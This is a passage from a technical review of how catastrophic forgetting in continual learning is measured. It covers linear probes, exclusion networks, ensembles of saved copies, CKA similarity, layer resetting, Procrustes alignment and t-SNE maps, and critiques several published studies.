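Both the output and the probe lost nearly all the accuracy that training on the task had added. The output's drop was about five times as large because training had added much more to its accuracy. The probe had already reached 0.70 before the network was trained on the task, and training raised it only to 0.84. Comparing the drops alone therefore makes the representation look more robust than it was.

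The two starting points differ because a new task's readout has random weights until training on that task begins, so its accuracy is at chance. The probe is trained on labelled examples, and its accuracy depends on how well the existing features describe them. Hess and colleagues compare the difference to asking someone which pictures belong to an unknown category, and asking again after showing them a member of it.

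Their main experiments used Split MiniImageNet, which randomly divides 100 ImageNet classes into 20 tasks of five classes each. They trained a ResNet-18 on 19 of the tasks in sequence, for 50 passes each, without any method for preventing forgetting. They held back the remaining task to test the representation on classes the network had not been trained on. They repeated everything five times with different divisions of the classes.

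The network's accuracy on the sixth task stayed at chance until training on that task began, while probe accuracy on it rose as the network trained on the first five. Later training removed nearly all of what the sixth task had added, by either measure. The same was true of the other later tasks, where the representation lost at least as large a share of its gain as the output did. The first few tasks were exceptions. For the first task especially, the probe's relative forgetting levelled off after one or two more tasks, while the output's rose to about 100 percent.

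The ratio becomes unreliable when a task adds little to the probe score. Each five-class task in MiniImageNet has 500 test images, so an accuracy near 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.018 from the choice of images alone. If a task raises the score by only 0.02, the ratio is mostly noise. This is a risk with Barlow Twins, a method that learns from images without labels, because Hess and colleagues found that any single task added very little to its representations. The ratio can also exceed 100 percent if the score ends below its starting point, or turn negative if later tasks push the score above its earlier peak. It is best to report the three scores along with the ratio.

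Later tasks can also hide forgetting by teaching general features that raise the probe's score on earlier tasks. This problem is worst for the first task in a sequence, because its "before" score comes from an untrained network. Suppose the probe scores 0.45 on the untrained network, 0.69 after the first task and 0.65 at the end (again invented numbers). Relative forgetting is 0.04 / 0.24, or 17 percent, which suggests that most of the gain survived, but the later tasks might have raised the score to 0.65 even if the network had never trained on the first.

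### The exclusion network

To find out, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with the task in question left out. This exclusion network can learn everything that the other tasks teach, but it has nothing specific to the missing task to remember. They then fitted a probe for that task to each network and subtracted:

advantage from having seen the task = probe accuracy of the full network − probe accuracy of the exclusion network

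Before the task, the two networks have had the same training, so the difference should be about zero. Just after the task, the exclusion network has had the same training as the full network had just before it, so the difference is the gain that relative forgetting uses as its denominator. From then on, both networks train on the same later tasks. The table gives the results for the first nine tasks, with standard errors over the five runs.

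| Task left out | Advantage just after the task | Advantage after all 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.234 ± 0.024 | 0.001 ± 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.159 ± 0.015 | 0.002 ± 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.151 ± 0.025 | 0.008 ± 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.165 ± 0.015 | 0.018 ± 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.119 ± 0.010 | 0.023 ± 0.012 |
| 6 | 0.132 ± 0.012 | 0.010 ± 0.010 |
| 7 | 0.140 ± 0.014 | 0.012 ± 0.015 |
| 8 | 0.130 ± 0.021 | 0.005 ± 0.007 |
| 9 | 0.153 ± 0.008 | 0.012 ± 0.012 |

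On average, the advantage fell from about 15 points to 1. For the first task it fell from 23.4 points to 0.1, even though that task had seemed to resist forgetting. Its probe score stayed up because the network kept learning the same general features from the other tasks. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, which concludes that plain fine-tuning often causes little representation forgetting, also has a 20-task MiniImageNet experiment that tracks probe accuracy on the first task.

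All nine final differences are positive, which may mean that a faint trace of each task remains. But none is more than twice its standard error, and Hess and colleagues draw no conclusion from them. The exclusion network also trains on one fewer task, so a small advantage for the full network could come from an extra round of general training.

A difference of zero means that earlier training on the old task no longer helps. A probe on the final representation may still do far better than guessing on that task.

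The result held up fairly well when Hess and colleagues varied the training. On CIFAR-100 they found the same trends, though sometimes weaker, which they attribute to the shorter sequence. Contrastive training and Barlow Twins also left an advantage close to zero on average. Replay with up to 100 stored images per class reduced forgetting, but the final advantage on the sixth task stayed small. Learning without Forgetting, however, kept some information specific to that task.

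Even when Hess and colleagues started with a network pretrained on all of ImageNet, which includes the MiniImageNet classes, sequential training soon eroded its general features. They suggest that the network could not relearn these features from any single five-class task.

Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues independently reproduced part of this work in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025). They trained a ResNet-18 on a sequence of CIFAR-100 tasks and tracked the accuracy of a probe for the fifth task over five runs. The accuracy quickly dropped back to its level before that task. They did not repeat the exclusion or ensemble experiments, so their result confirms the shape of the forgetting curve but does not show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from other tasks.

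Kozal and colleagues also looked at unusual training images, those that a network tends to classify correctly only if it has trained on them. Probe scores for these images followed the same curve as those for the test images, although one might expect a network to lose unusual images sooner than typical ones. Probes on representations from other tasks also classified a substantial portion of them correctly. An image that counts as memorised in ordinary training therefore may not be memorised by a network trained sequentially.

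Exclusion networks require extra training, but the experimenter can limit it by starting from the checkpoint saved just before the omitted task and training only on the tasks that follow. Omitting the first task requires the most extra training, because the whole remaining sequence has to run again from random weights.

### What forgetting costs on tasks the network has never seen

Hess and colleagues tested whether forgetting matters only to people who still care about the old tasks. They measured what they call knowledge accumulation, the rise in probe accuracy over an untrained network on a task held back from training.

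They compared the final network with an ensemble of saved copies, one from the end of each task. They passed each image through every copy, joined the representations into one vector, and trained a single linear probe to classify images from it. Because the copies come from the same plain sequential training, the ensemble differs from the single network only in keeping what that network learned and later lost.

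The ensemble and the single network are identical after the first task. From then to the end of the sequence, the ensemble improved by 27.4 percent on the unseen task and the single network by 9.3 percent. These figures make sense as percentages of the score after the first task, because the gains over the whole sequence were 0.365 for the ensemble and 0.249 for the single network, a difference of 11.6 points rather than 18.1. On that reading, the untrained network scored about 0.45, both models scored about 0.64 after the first task, and the final scores were about 0.82 for the ensemble and 0.70 for the single network. The ensemble therefore gained about 18 points after the first task and the single network about 6.

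The ensemble's probe also receives far more input features, which could account for some of its lead. Hess and colleagues controlled for this with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions along which the data vary most. When they reduced the ensemble's combined representation to the size of a single network's, the ensemble did slightly worse than before but still much better than the single network.

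Knowledge accumulation also ranks methods differently from forgetting scores.

| Method | Average probe accuracy just after each task | Gain on the unseen task over an untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.860 | 0.249 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 0.815 | 0.247 |
| Replay, 100 images per class | 0.821 | 0.309 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 0.792 | 0.259 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 0.852 | 0.321 |
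| PackNet | 0.792 | 0.195 |
| Ensemble of saved copies | 0.864 | 0.365 |

PackNet forgets nothing because it reserves separate weights for each task, but it gained the least on the unseen task. Features that serve only one task do little for new classes. Memory Aware Synapses, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for old tasks, and replay with 20 images per class both had lower relative forgetting than plain fine-tuning, but neither accumulated noticeably more knowledge. They learned less from each task to begin with, which the first column shows but a forgetting score alone would not.

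### Forgetting data and never seeing it together

The performance gap between a continual learner and a network trained on all the data at once, which researchers often use to measure forgetting, can also reflect features the continual learner never learned. A network trained on cats and cows together has to learn features that separate them, while one trained on cats first and cows later may never need to.

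*Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* measures this effect and calls it co-observation. It splits a dataset at random into four parts that all contain the same classes, so the classes don't change between training stages. The sequential network trains on one part after another. An incremental joint network also trains in four stages, but at each stage it has all the data so far. The offline joint network trains on the whole dataset in a single stage, and the ensemble again joins the saved copies of the sequential network. A probe trained on the whole dataset scores all of them. ImageNet-100 in the table is a subset of 100 ImageNet classes.

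| Network after the final stage | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 64.64% | 78.27% |
| Ensemble of saved copies | 70.39% | 80.55% |
| Incremental joint training | 74.29% | 82.75% |
| Offline joint training | 75.18% | 83.68% |

On CIFAR-100, offline joint training scores 10.5 points higher than plain sequential training. Forgetting accounts for 5.8 of those points, measured as the gap between sequential training and the ensemble. The next 3.9 points are the co-observation effect, because the ensemble keeps every feature but none of its copies trained on all the data together. The last 0.9 points reflect loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn after long training. Counting the whole gap as forgetting would nearly double the forgetting estimate. On ImageNet-100, forgetting accounts for 2.3 points and co-observation for 2.2.

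A small experiment with handwritten digits illustrates the mechanism. The first task was to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, and the second was to tell small digits from large ones in noisy images. The networks were then tested on telling odd from even in noisy images. The ensemble beat plain sequential training, and joint training beat the ensemble. Networks trained on both tasks together were better than the ensemble's separate copies at applying what they learned about noise to telling odd digits from even ones.

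The ensemble is an imperfect stand-in for a network that never forgets. Each copy comes from a network that was losing old features, so its later learning could not build on the features it had lost. The paper checks this by taking the copies from networks trained with methods that retain more, such as Learning without Forgetting. The new ensembles were at best slightly better than the old ones and still performed well below incremental joint training.

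The same comparison helps explain why replay works. On ImageNet-100, storing about 15 percent of each earlier part brought the probe score to 80.55 percent, matching the ensemble, and storing 30 percent brought it to 81.27. Replay can pass the ensemble by more than a method that only prevents forgetting should, because it mixes old and new images in the same batches. Learning without Forgetting, which stores no images, reached 79.93 percent.

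### Testing a claim that forgotten knowledge survives

*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, a June 2026 preprint by Ayushman Trivedi and Bhavika Melwani, concludes that networks forget mainly because the readout loses access to information, and that little of the information beneath it is erased. It makes this strong claim without most of these comparisons. Trivedi and Melwani trained a ResNet-18 on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks with no protection against forgetting, and its accuracy on the first task fell from 0.548 to 0.000. A probe on the last layer scored 0.616 just after that task and 0.468 at the end. They divide the second score by the first and describe the result, 76 percent, as retention.

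The ratio counts all accuracy above zero as learned, but guessing among ten classes already gives 0.10, and a probe on an untrained network would probably do better than that. The preprint reports no such probe. Relative forgetting would be 0.148 / 0.516, or 29 percent, if that probe scored 0.10, and 47 percent if it scored 0.30. Neither figure would be conclusive for a first task, because the nine later tasks also shaped the backbone, and there is no exclusion network to measure their contribution.

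Probes on earlier layers suggest that later tasks contributed a good deal to the probe scores. A probe on the first block of layers scored 0.645 on the first task just after training on it and 0.669 at the end of the sequence, which was better than the complete network had done just after that training. Memory can't explain the rise, and Trivedi and Melwani suggest that later training refined these features. By the same reasoning, some of the last layer's 0.468 may come from later tasks.

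It is also uncertain how well the probe was fitted. In addition to the last-layer probe, Trivedi and Melwani trained a new readout on the frozen backbone, and it reached 0.415. In a standard ResNet-18, both are linear classifiers on the same 512 numbers, so their scores should match. The 5-point difference is more than a third of the 15-point loss that the probe was meant to measure. Trivedi and Melwani attribute the difference to interference when a single readout combines features from all layers, but the readout of a standard ResNet-18 receives only the last layer's output.

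The preprint also presents saved checkpoints as evidence. Each checkpoint, tested after the whole sequence had finished, had the same accuracy as when it was saved, because a saved file does not change while another copy of the network trains. The final network has no access to those files, so their accuracy is not evidence that it stored anything. The preprint also gives two different accuracies for the first task just after training, 0.548 and 0.630. The new readout recovers 76 percent of the lower figure and 66 percent of the higher one.

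The probe's 0.468 and the network's 0.000 may not have been measured over the same set of classes. The new readout trained only on the first task's data, so it chose among ten classes, and the probe presumably did too. A network choosing among those ten classes would get about 0.10 by guessing, and exactly 0.10 if it gave the same answer every time. To get all 1,000 test images wrong, it would have to swap classes systematically, as the half-turn does in the toy network. An accuracy of zero would be expected if the network chose among all 100 classes and always picked one from a recent task. The preprint does not state how many classes the network chose among. If it was all 100, part of the 0.468 gap comes from the probe having fewer classes to choose from.

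A follow-up, *The Stable Recovery Manifold* (Trivedi and Melwani, 2026), seems to avoid this problem because it describes the readout as task-specific. Accuracy on the first task fell from 0.770 to 0.094, close to chance for ten classes. Averaged over the ten checkpoints, the network's own accuracy was 0.187, the probe's was 0.659 and a new readout's was 0.696. This is better evidence that the readout fails much sooner than the features. But none of the experiments includes an untrained network or an exclusion network, so the source of the surviving accuracy remains unknown.

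The follow-up's main new claim has a related weakness. At every checkpoint, Trivedi and Melwani reduced the probe's weights to the smallest number of directions that kept 90 percent of its accuracy. This was always 7, 8 or 9 of the 512 available, which they interpreted as a compact, stable store of old knowledge. But a linear probe for ten classes has one row of weights per class, so it can't use more than ten directions, even on an untrained network. The number would have stayed low even if the directions had changed completely.

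Their data do support a narrower conclusion. After nine more tasks, refitting the readout on the last layer with labelled images still classified the first task's ten classes with 42 to 47 percent accuracy, much better than guessing. The probe lost most accuracy in the last block of layers. It is unclear whether the first task left anything specific behind, but the CIFAR-100 results of Hess and colleagues make a small remainder more likely than a large one. Relearning tests would help show whether the network itself can use what the probe finds.

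The table lists the comparison networks with the question that each one answers about a task.

| Comparison network | Question it answers | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, same layers | How much of the probe score needs no training at all? | One more probe |
| Checkpoint just before the task | How much could the probe already do from earlier tasks? | One saved copy and a probe |
| Checkpoint just after the task | What was the score before later training could reduce it? | One saved copy and a probe |
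| Exclusion network | Does having trained on the task still give any advantage? | A training run without the task |
| Ensemble of saved copies | How much better would the representation be if the network had lost no features? | One saved copy per task and a larger probe |
| Joint training on all the data | How much more could the network have learned by seeing the data together? (Compare with the ensemble, using incremental joint training to allow for loss of plasticity.) | One or more training runs with all the data |

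## Finding which layer changed, and whether the readout or the features failed

A probe on the last representation does not show where the damage arose, even with the right comparison network. Every earlier layer contributes to that representation, so the damage may come from a change in the last block or from a small shift near the input that later layers magnified. The readout may also have failed while the features beneath it are still good. To distinguish these cases, experimenters usually start from two checkpoints, one saved just after the old task and one after the last task.

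### Scoring how much each layer changed

The quickest test, which needs no labels, is to run the same old-task images through both checkpoints and score how similar the activations are at each layer. The usual score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) adapted for comparing neural networks.

Let X be a table of activations from the earlier checkpoint, with one row per image and one column per activation, and let Y be the same table from the later checkpoint. Centring subtracts each column's mean from that column. Then

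CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1. The numerator also has a second reading. Take the dot product between the activations of every pair of images, once for each checkpoint, and ‖YᵀX‖² measures how well the two lists of dot products agree. Two checkpoints therefore score high if the same pairs of images have similar activations in both, whichever units produce them.

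In the toy network, with one image from each class, X has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0). After the rotation by 90 degrees, Y has the rows (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each of the three products in the formula then has a single non-zero entry, 2, so CKA is 2² / (2 × 2) = 1. The score stays the same after rotating the activations, reordering the units, or multiplying all activations by the same non-zero number. After the collapse, every entry of Y is zero, so the score is undefined.

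Two influential papers on forgetting, *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* and one by Ramasesh and colleagues, print the CKA formula with the two norms in the denominator wrongly squared. In the toy example, that version gives 0.25 instead of 1 for a set of activations compared with itself, and the score changes if the activations double. Both papers describe CKA as unaffected by scaling, so the error is probably only in the printed formula, but code written from it would give wrong scores.

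### High scores for lost information, low scores for harmless change

Some invertible linear changes to a representation alter its CKA score, although none of them affect a linear probe. Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA this way deliberately. They proved that a score unaffected by all such changes gives the same value for any two representations that have at least as many activations as there are images, provided the images' activations are linearly independent. Because of this design, CKA and a probe can disagree completely.

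Suppose a layer has two activations and the old task has four images. The two class A images have activations (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and the two class B images have activations (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The first activation might reflect brightness, which does not depend on the class, and only the second separates the classes.

| Change between the checkpoints | Best linear probe, before and after | CKA |
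|---|---|---|
| The plane rotates | 100%, 100% | 1 |
| The first activation shrinks tenfold and the second grows tenfold | 100%, 100% | 0.02 |
| The first activation disappears | 100%, 100% | 0.01 |
| The second activation disappears | 100%, 50% | 0.99995 |
| The second activation is missing at first and then appears | 50%, 100% | 0.99995 |

The activations that vary most dominate the CKA score, whether or not they matter for the task. The last two rows have the same CKA because swapping X and Y does not change the result, so CKA cannot distinguish a loss from an improvement. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* makes the same objection and recommends linear probes, whose accuracy can rise as well as fall.

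Real networks show similar problems. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 and shifted one class's activations by increasing distances in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell quickly to about 0, although a single linear classifier was still more than 90 percent accurate on both.

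They also proved that moving a single image's activations can have nearly the same effect. As the activations move farther, CKA approaches roughly √D / n, where n is the number of images and D is the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. This assumes that the image's activations were of typical size before the move. With 10,000 images and 25 directions, the limit is about 0.0005. In their experiment, the activations had to move very far before CKA became low.

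High CKA scores can also mislead. Davari, Horoi and colleagues compared a network trained normally with one trained on random labels and one not trained at all. Their early layers had fairly high CKA scores, but the filters looked very different and probes showed that the layers were not equally useful. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to produce chosen patterns in its grid of CKA scores between layers, including one shaped like a Christmas tree. Accuracy fell only from 85.9 percent to between 85.3 and 85.7 percent.

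They do not reject CKA, since some of these changes may never occur in ordinary training, but they recommend using several measures together. For forgetting, the natural second measure is a probe at each layer, which tests whether the change affected the old task.

### Chance similarity and the number of images

CKA also depends on the number of images. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated representations score above zero, by an amount that grows roughly with the ratio of activations to images. For two sets of pure noise with d activations and n images, the expected score is about d / (n + d), so a 512-dimensional layer would score about 0.5 on 500 images and 0.05 on 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller.

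Without a correction, two layers of different widths have different chance levels, and the wider one can look more stable than it is. The correction repeatedly shuffles the rows of one table, so that each image's activations are paired with those of a different image, recomputing the score each time. Scores typical of the shuffled tables become 0, and the rest are rescaled so that a perfect match stays at 1.

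*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that a popular corrected estimator can give arbitrarily low scores for perfectly aligned representations when the experimenter samples both the inputs and the units. Recording every unit in a layer avoids this problem.

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimator of CKA is free of bias. They analyse a related distance that subtracts where CKA divides:

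distance² = S(X, X) + S(Y, Y) − 2 S(X, Y)

Here S(X, Y) is CKA's numerator, averaged over images and units. The squared distance has an unbiased estimator, whose error shrinks as the numbers of images and units grow, at a rate that does not depend on how complex the inputs are. It is also a true distance, which helps when comparing a series of checkpoints. But unlike CKA, it changes when all activations grow by the same factor, and Xiong and colleagues don't claim that it is better in general.

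### Freezing and resetting layers

Ramasesh and colleagues used CKA to locate forgetting and then checked the result by changing the network. The VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks learned CIFAR-10 in two halves, and they compared each stage, or block of layers, before and after the second half. Stages near the input barely changed, while those near the output changed a lot.

They found the same pattern in a harder setting, where the categories stayed the same but their contents changed. A network might learn "aquatic mammals" from dolphins and later from whales, using the same readout for both.

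Chance similarity may have exaggerated this pattern. The first stage of the VGG network outputs 4,096 activations and the last outputs 128, so chance similarity was probably higher in the early stages. A deep layer's activations also reflect changes in all the layers before it, so a low score does not show that the layer's own weights are responsible. Changing the weights directly is a better test of that.

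One experiment froze the lowest layers while the network learned the second task. Freezing the first few had little effect on second-task accuracy, so the new task didn't require those layers to change. This result does not show whether changes in those layers would have harmed the first task.

The reset experiment tests this more directly. After training on the second task, the researchers restored a block of layers to the weights saved at the end of the first task and measured first-task accuracy again. Resetting the highest layers raised accuracy considerably more than resetting the same number of the lowest layers.

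Each task had its own readout, so the first task's readout stayed the same throughout. Resetting the highest layers therefore restored features close to those the old readout had learned to use. This would improve performance on the first task whether later training had destroyed information or only moved it, so the reset locates the damage but can't distinguish between these two cases.

In a further experiment, the lower stages were frozen after the second task, while the upper stages were reset to their earlier weights and retrained on the first task. Retraining just the last couple of stages nearly restored the original accuracy, so the frozen stages still carried most of what the first task needed. In some cases accuracy rose above its original level, which suggests that the second task had improved the middle layers.

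Elastic weight consolidation and replay both made the deeper layers change less, and increasing the strength of either method reduced the change further. However, a layer can change without causing forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues built a network with fixed features in which the two tasks' representations were at right angles to each other. The last layer's weights changed substantially during the second task, but the network's answers on the first task stayed the same because the changes lay in directions that the first task did not use.

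The layers that change most are also not necessarily the ones to protect. Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *Layers Matter*, derive forgetting as a sum of one term per layer, each weighted by the layer's largest curvature, which measures how sharply the old task's loss rises when the weights move in the worst direction. A small change in a sensitive layer can therefore do more harm than a large change in an insensitive one. The derivation assumes that layers do not interact in their effect on the loss. They recommend protecting early layers strongly and letting deeper ones move, which improved average performance and reduced forgetting when they applied it to elastic weight consolidation and another method.

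### Retraining everything above a frozen layer

A linear probe on a middle layer can miss information that the rest of the network could still use. Murata, Toyota and Ohara (2020), in *What is Happening Inside a Continual Learning Model?*, avoid this by retraining the rest of the network. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network on the task sequence.
2. Freeze the layers up to a chosen depth and give all the layers above them new random weights.
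3. Train the upper layers on the data of all tasks together.
4. Repeat with the tasks in rotated order and average the results, so that one difficult task does not distort them.

The retrained network's test accuracy is called its partial retrain accuracy. If it is lower than the accuracy of a network trained on all tasks together from the start, the frozen layers are the cause.

They used five tasks of two classes each, with one readout for all ten classes. On MNIST, the shortfall appeared only at the output, so the networks forgot while their features stayed usable. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the shortfall first appeared at the fourth of six measuring points, the last of which was the final output. On CIFAR-10, it first appeared at the second. The shortfall grew with depth on both datasets, in line with Ramasesh and colleagues, but on harder images it also reached shallow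 layers.

Some of the shortfall may not be forgetting. The comparison network learned all ten classes together, so the shortfall also includes the co-observation effect, which could be large when each task has only two classes.

The method also distinguishes failure of the readout from failure of the features. Learning without Forgetting and Synaptic Intelligence, which penalises changes to important weights, both reduced the shortfall at the fifth measuring point, just before the output, compared with plain fine-tuning, but neither reduced forgetting at the output. Replay helped at both the fifth point and the output. The methods differed little near the shallowest affected layers.

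Murata and colleagues also scored each task separately. With plain fine-tuning, the later tasks had the highest scores at every affected depth. With replay on CIFAR-10, the first task had the highest score at the third point, while the later tasks had the highest scores at the fifth. The middle layers had thus kept features from the first task but had learned the later tasks less well.

### Dividing the accuracy loss into parts

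In *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, Anthes and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy loss comes from the readout. They pretrained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and then trained it on ten tasks from CIFAR-100, with a new readout for each task. They repeated this five times with classes randomly assigned to tasks.

After each task, they measured accuracy on every task in three ways. The first used the task's original readout. The second used a diagnostic readout, a linear probe trained on the current representation. The third used the original readout after a Procrustes transformation had moved the current activations back towards their old positions. A Procrustes transformation is the combination of rotation, shift and uniform rescaling that best matches one set of points to another. It preserves the shape of the point cloud, so it can undo the toy network's rotation but not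 a stretch in one direction.

Suppose that accuracy on a task was 80 percent just after learning (these numbers are invented). Later, the original readout scores 30 percent, the aligned activations with the original readout score 50 percent, and the diagnostic readout scores 70 percent. The 50 lost points then divide as follows:

| Part of the loss | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment that preserves the shape of the representation | 50 − 30 | 20 |
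| Misalignment that deforms it, which a new linear readout can still handle | 70 − 50 | 20 |
| Information that no linear readout recovers | 80 − 70 | 10 |

In the experiment, misalignment was the largest part of the loss, and only a small part remained after refitting. Alignment closed about half the gap between the original and diagnostic readouts. The same subtraction on the ten-task CIFAR-100 experiment in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* gives a misalignment of 44.0 of the 61.4 points lost, or 72 percent.

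Refitting needs labelled examples of the old task, while alignment needs no labels but needs the old task's inputs and their activations at the earlier checkpoint. *Diagnosing Catastrophe* suggests tackling misalignment directly instead of restricting what the network can learn. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* follows individual features, which can show how the misalignment arises.

The misalignment share can be large even when the network has lost most of what the old task taught it. In the earlier invented example of relative forgetting, this method would attribute 0.47 of the lost accuracy to misalignment and 0.12 to lost information, although the representation had lost 86 percent of what training on the task had added. The method tends to count as misalignment any accuracy that a probe could already reach from other tasks' features.

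Anthes and colleagues partly address this by testing each task before the network trained on it. Features from earlier tasks did transfer, but the diagnostic readout improved sharply when the network learned the task, and it stayed above its earlier level through the following tasks. Some of the gain therefore seems to have survived, but it is hard to know how much without an exclusion network.

### Why deeper layers might lose more

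Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, offer a theory of these layer differences. Probe accuracy is hard to analyse mathematically, so they define a substitute called representation discrepancy. For one layer, it is

D = min over T of max over x of ‖old(x) − T new(x)‖

Here old(x) and new(x) are the layer's activations for an old-task image x at the earlier and later checkpoints, and T is any matrix. The discrepancy is the largest error on any image after the best linear map from the new activations back to the old ones. If it is zero, any linear classifier that worked on the old representation has an equivalent on the new one, as Gu and colleagues argue.

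For the five changes in the four-image table, the discrepancy is 0, 0, 10, 1 and 0. Unlike CKA, it is zero when useful information appears and positive when that information disappears. But it is largest when the irrelevant first activation disappears, which does not hurt the probe. So a low discrepancy is good evidence that a probe would lose little, but the probe may lose nothing even when the discrepancy is high.

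Their first theorem gives an upper bound:

D ≤ μ c R (ω² + ω) / (ω² + 1)

R is the length of the longest activation vector that the old task produced in the layer at the earlier checkpoint. ω is the distance that the activations one layer below have moved, relative to their size. The constants μ and c depend on the network and the data. In the proof, the error is treated as the sum of two parts, one from the change in the layer's input and one from the change in its weights, and T is chosen as a compromise between them.

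As ω grows, the bound rises to a peak and then settles at μcR. The paper puts the peak about 35 percent above this final level, but the formula gives 21 percent. Kim, Kim and Sohn call the rise the forgetting phase and the levelling off the saturation phase.

In the experiments, R grew roughly in proportion to a layer's depth, so the final bound was higher for deeper layers. This growth was measured and does not follow from the theorem. It is also easy to show that D has a ceiling. If T is the zero matrix, the error for each image is the length of its old activation vector, so D can never exceed R. Since μ and c are at least 1, the bound's final level is never tighter than R.

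A second theorem puts an upper limit on how quickly the bound reaches its peak. This limit rises with depth and falls with layer width, which is the basis for the conclusion that deeper layers forget faster and wider networks more slowly. An upper limit does not prove that deeper layers forget faster, so evidence for that claim has to come from the experiments.

Three assumptions carry the results:

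- **The old weights are recoverable.** For every layer, some matrix must turn the later weights back into the earlier ones. This excludes the toy network's collapse, because no matrix can restore a row that has become irrelevant to the output and lost its only non-zero entry. In tests on several networks, a trained matrix reduced the difference to almost zero.
- **Activations drift steadily.** The distance the activations move must grow in proportion to the number of later tasks. An earlier theorem by Guha and Lakshman supports the upper half of this assumption, but nobody has established the lower half.
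- **Wide networks change less.** The relative change in a layer's weights during each task must stay below a limit that shrinks as the network gets wider. Earlier experiments support this, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion about width.

The theory covers plain networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Most experiments instead used a nine-block ResNet, with 50 tasks of two CIFAR-100 classes each or 50 tasks of five low-resolution ImageNet classes each. After each task, Kim, Kim and Sohn trained probes for the first task.

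On both datasets, the drop in probe accuracy at the last block grew for about ten tasks and then levelled off. The drop was larger and levelled off sooner in deeper blocks, and it took longer to level off in networks with more channels. Representation discrepancy explained 88 percent of the variance in this drop on CIFAR-100 and 74 percent on ImageNet.

The timing is less certain than the overall pattern. They used the first peak of a smooth curve fitted to the probe losses to estimate when forgetting levelled off. A two-class CIFAR-100 task has only 200 test images, so a probe accuracy near 80 percent has a standard error of almost 3 points.

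Other results on width depend on what the researchers measured. Ramasesh and colleagues found that width had little effect on the drop in the network's own accuracy across a roughly tenfold range in the number of weights. Anthes and colleagues widened only the final hidden layer and found that misalignment, deformation and lost information all shrank. In the width experiment by Davari and colleagues, only the probe's accuracy clearly improved. Together, these results are clearer evidence that width helps the representation than that it helps the network's answers.

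The levelling off may not show that first-task knowledge survives. Kim, Kim and Sohn compared activations with those of the network just after the first task, and found that the final network's were much closer than a randomly initialised network's. They take this as evidence that the final network retained a good deal of information about the first task. But general features learned on the 49 later tasks could also explain this similarity, as they did for the first task in the experiments of Hess and colleagues.

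## Making and reading t-SNE maps of old-task data

Many continual-learning papers plot the network's representation of old-task data with t-SNE as well as measuring it. They run old-task images through a checkpoint, which might give 512 activations per image, and t-SNE reduces these to a two-dimensional map with one dot per image, coloured by class. If the colours form separate groups just after the network learns the task but are mixed together at the end of the sequence, authors usually conclude that the network has forgotten the task. They may be right, but t-SNE can also mix classes that a linear probe separates easily, and it can show groups where none exist.

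### How t-SNE places the dots

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). The steps below follow the formulas in Bergam, Snoeck and Verma's *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025). Here x_i is the list of activations for image i, y_i is its position on the page, and n is the number of images.

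1. For each image i, turn its distances to the other images into probabilities: p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_j − x_i‖² / 2σ_i²), divided by the sum of the same expression over all images other than i. Near neighbours get high probabilities and distant images almost none.
2. Choose the width σ_i so that these probabilities have the perplexity that the experimenter has set. Perplexity is 2 raised to the entropy of the probabilities. An image that spreads its probability equally over 30 others has a perplexity of 30, so the setting works as a rough number of neighbours.
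3. Average the two directions for each pair: P_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.
4. Give each image a position in the plane and compute Q_ij = 1 / (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²), divided by the sum over all pairs.
5. Move the dots step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is the sum over all pairs of P_ij × ln(P_ij / Q_ij).

Step 4 uses a Student-t curve instead of the Gaussian in step 1 because a plane has much less room than a 512-dimensional space. The Student-t curve falls more slowly. At distance 3 it is 0.1, while the Gaussian exp(−3²) is about 0.0001. Images that are moderately far apart in the original space can therefore sit far apart on the map instead of crowding into the middle.

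The divergence in step 5 weights the two kinds of error unequally. A pair with P = 0.01 and Q = 0.001 adds 0.023 to the sum, but a pair with the values swapped adds −0.002. Single terms can be negative even though the total can't. Separating true neighbours therefore increases the divergence much more than putting distant images side by side.

The divergence has many local minima. Most runs start from random positions and end in a nearby minimum, so the same activations can produce different maps.

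### Putting two checkpoints on one map

The axes of a t-SNE map have no meaning, because only the distances between dots enter the calculation. Rotating or mirroring the map leaves the divergence unchanged. A class at the top left of one map and the bottom right of another hasn't necessarily moved. To show movement, the experimenter has to pool the activations from both checkpoints and run t-SNE once, so that each image appears as two dots on the same map.

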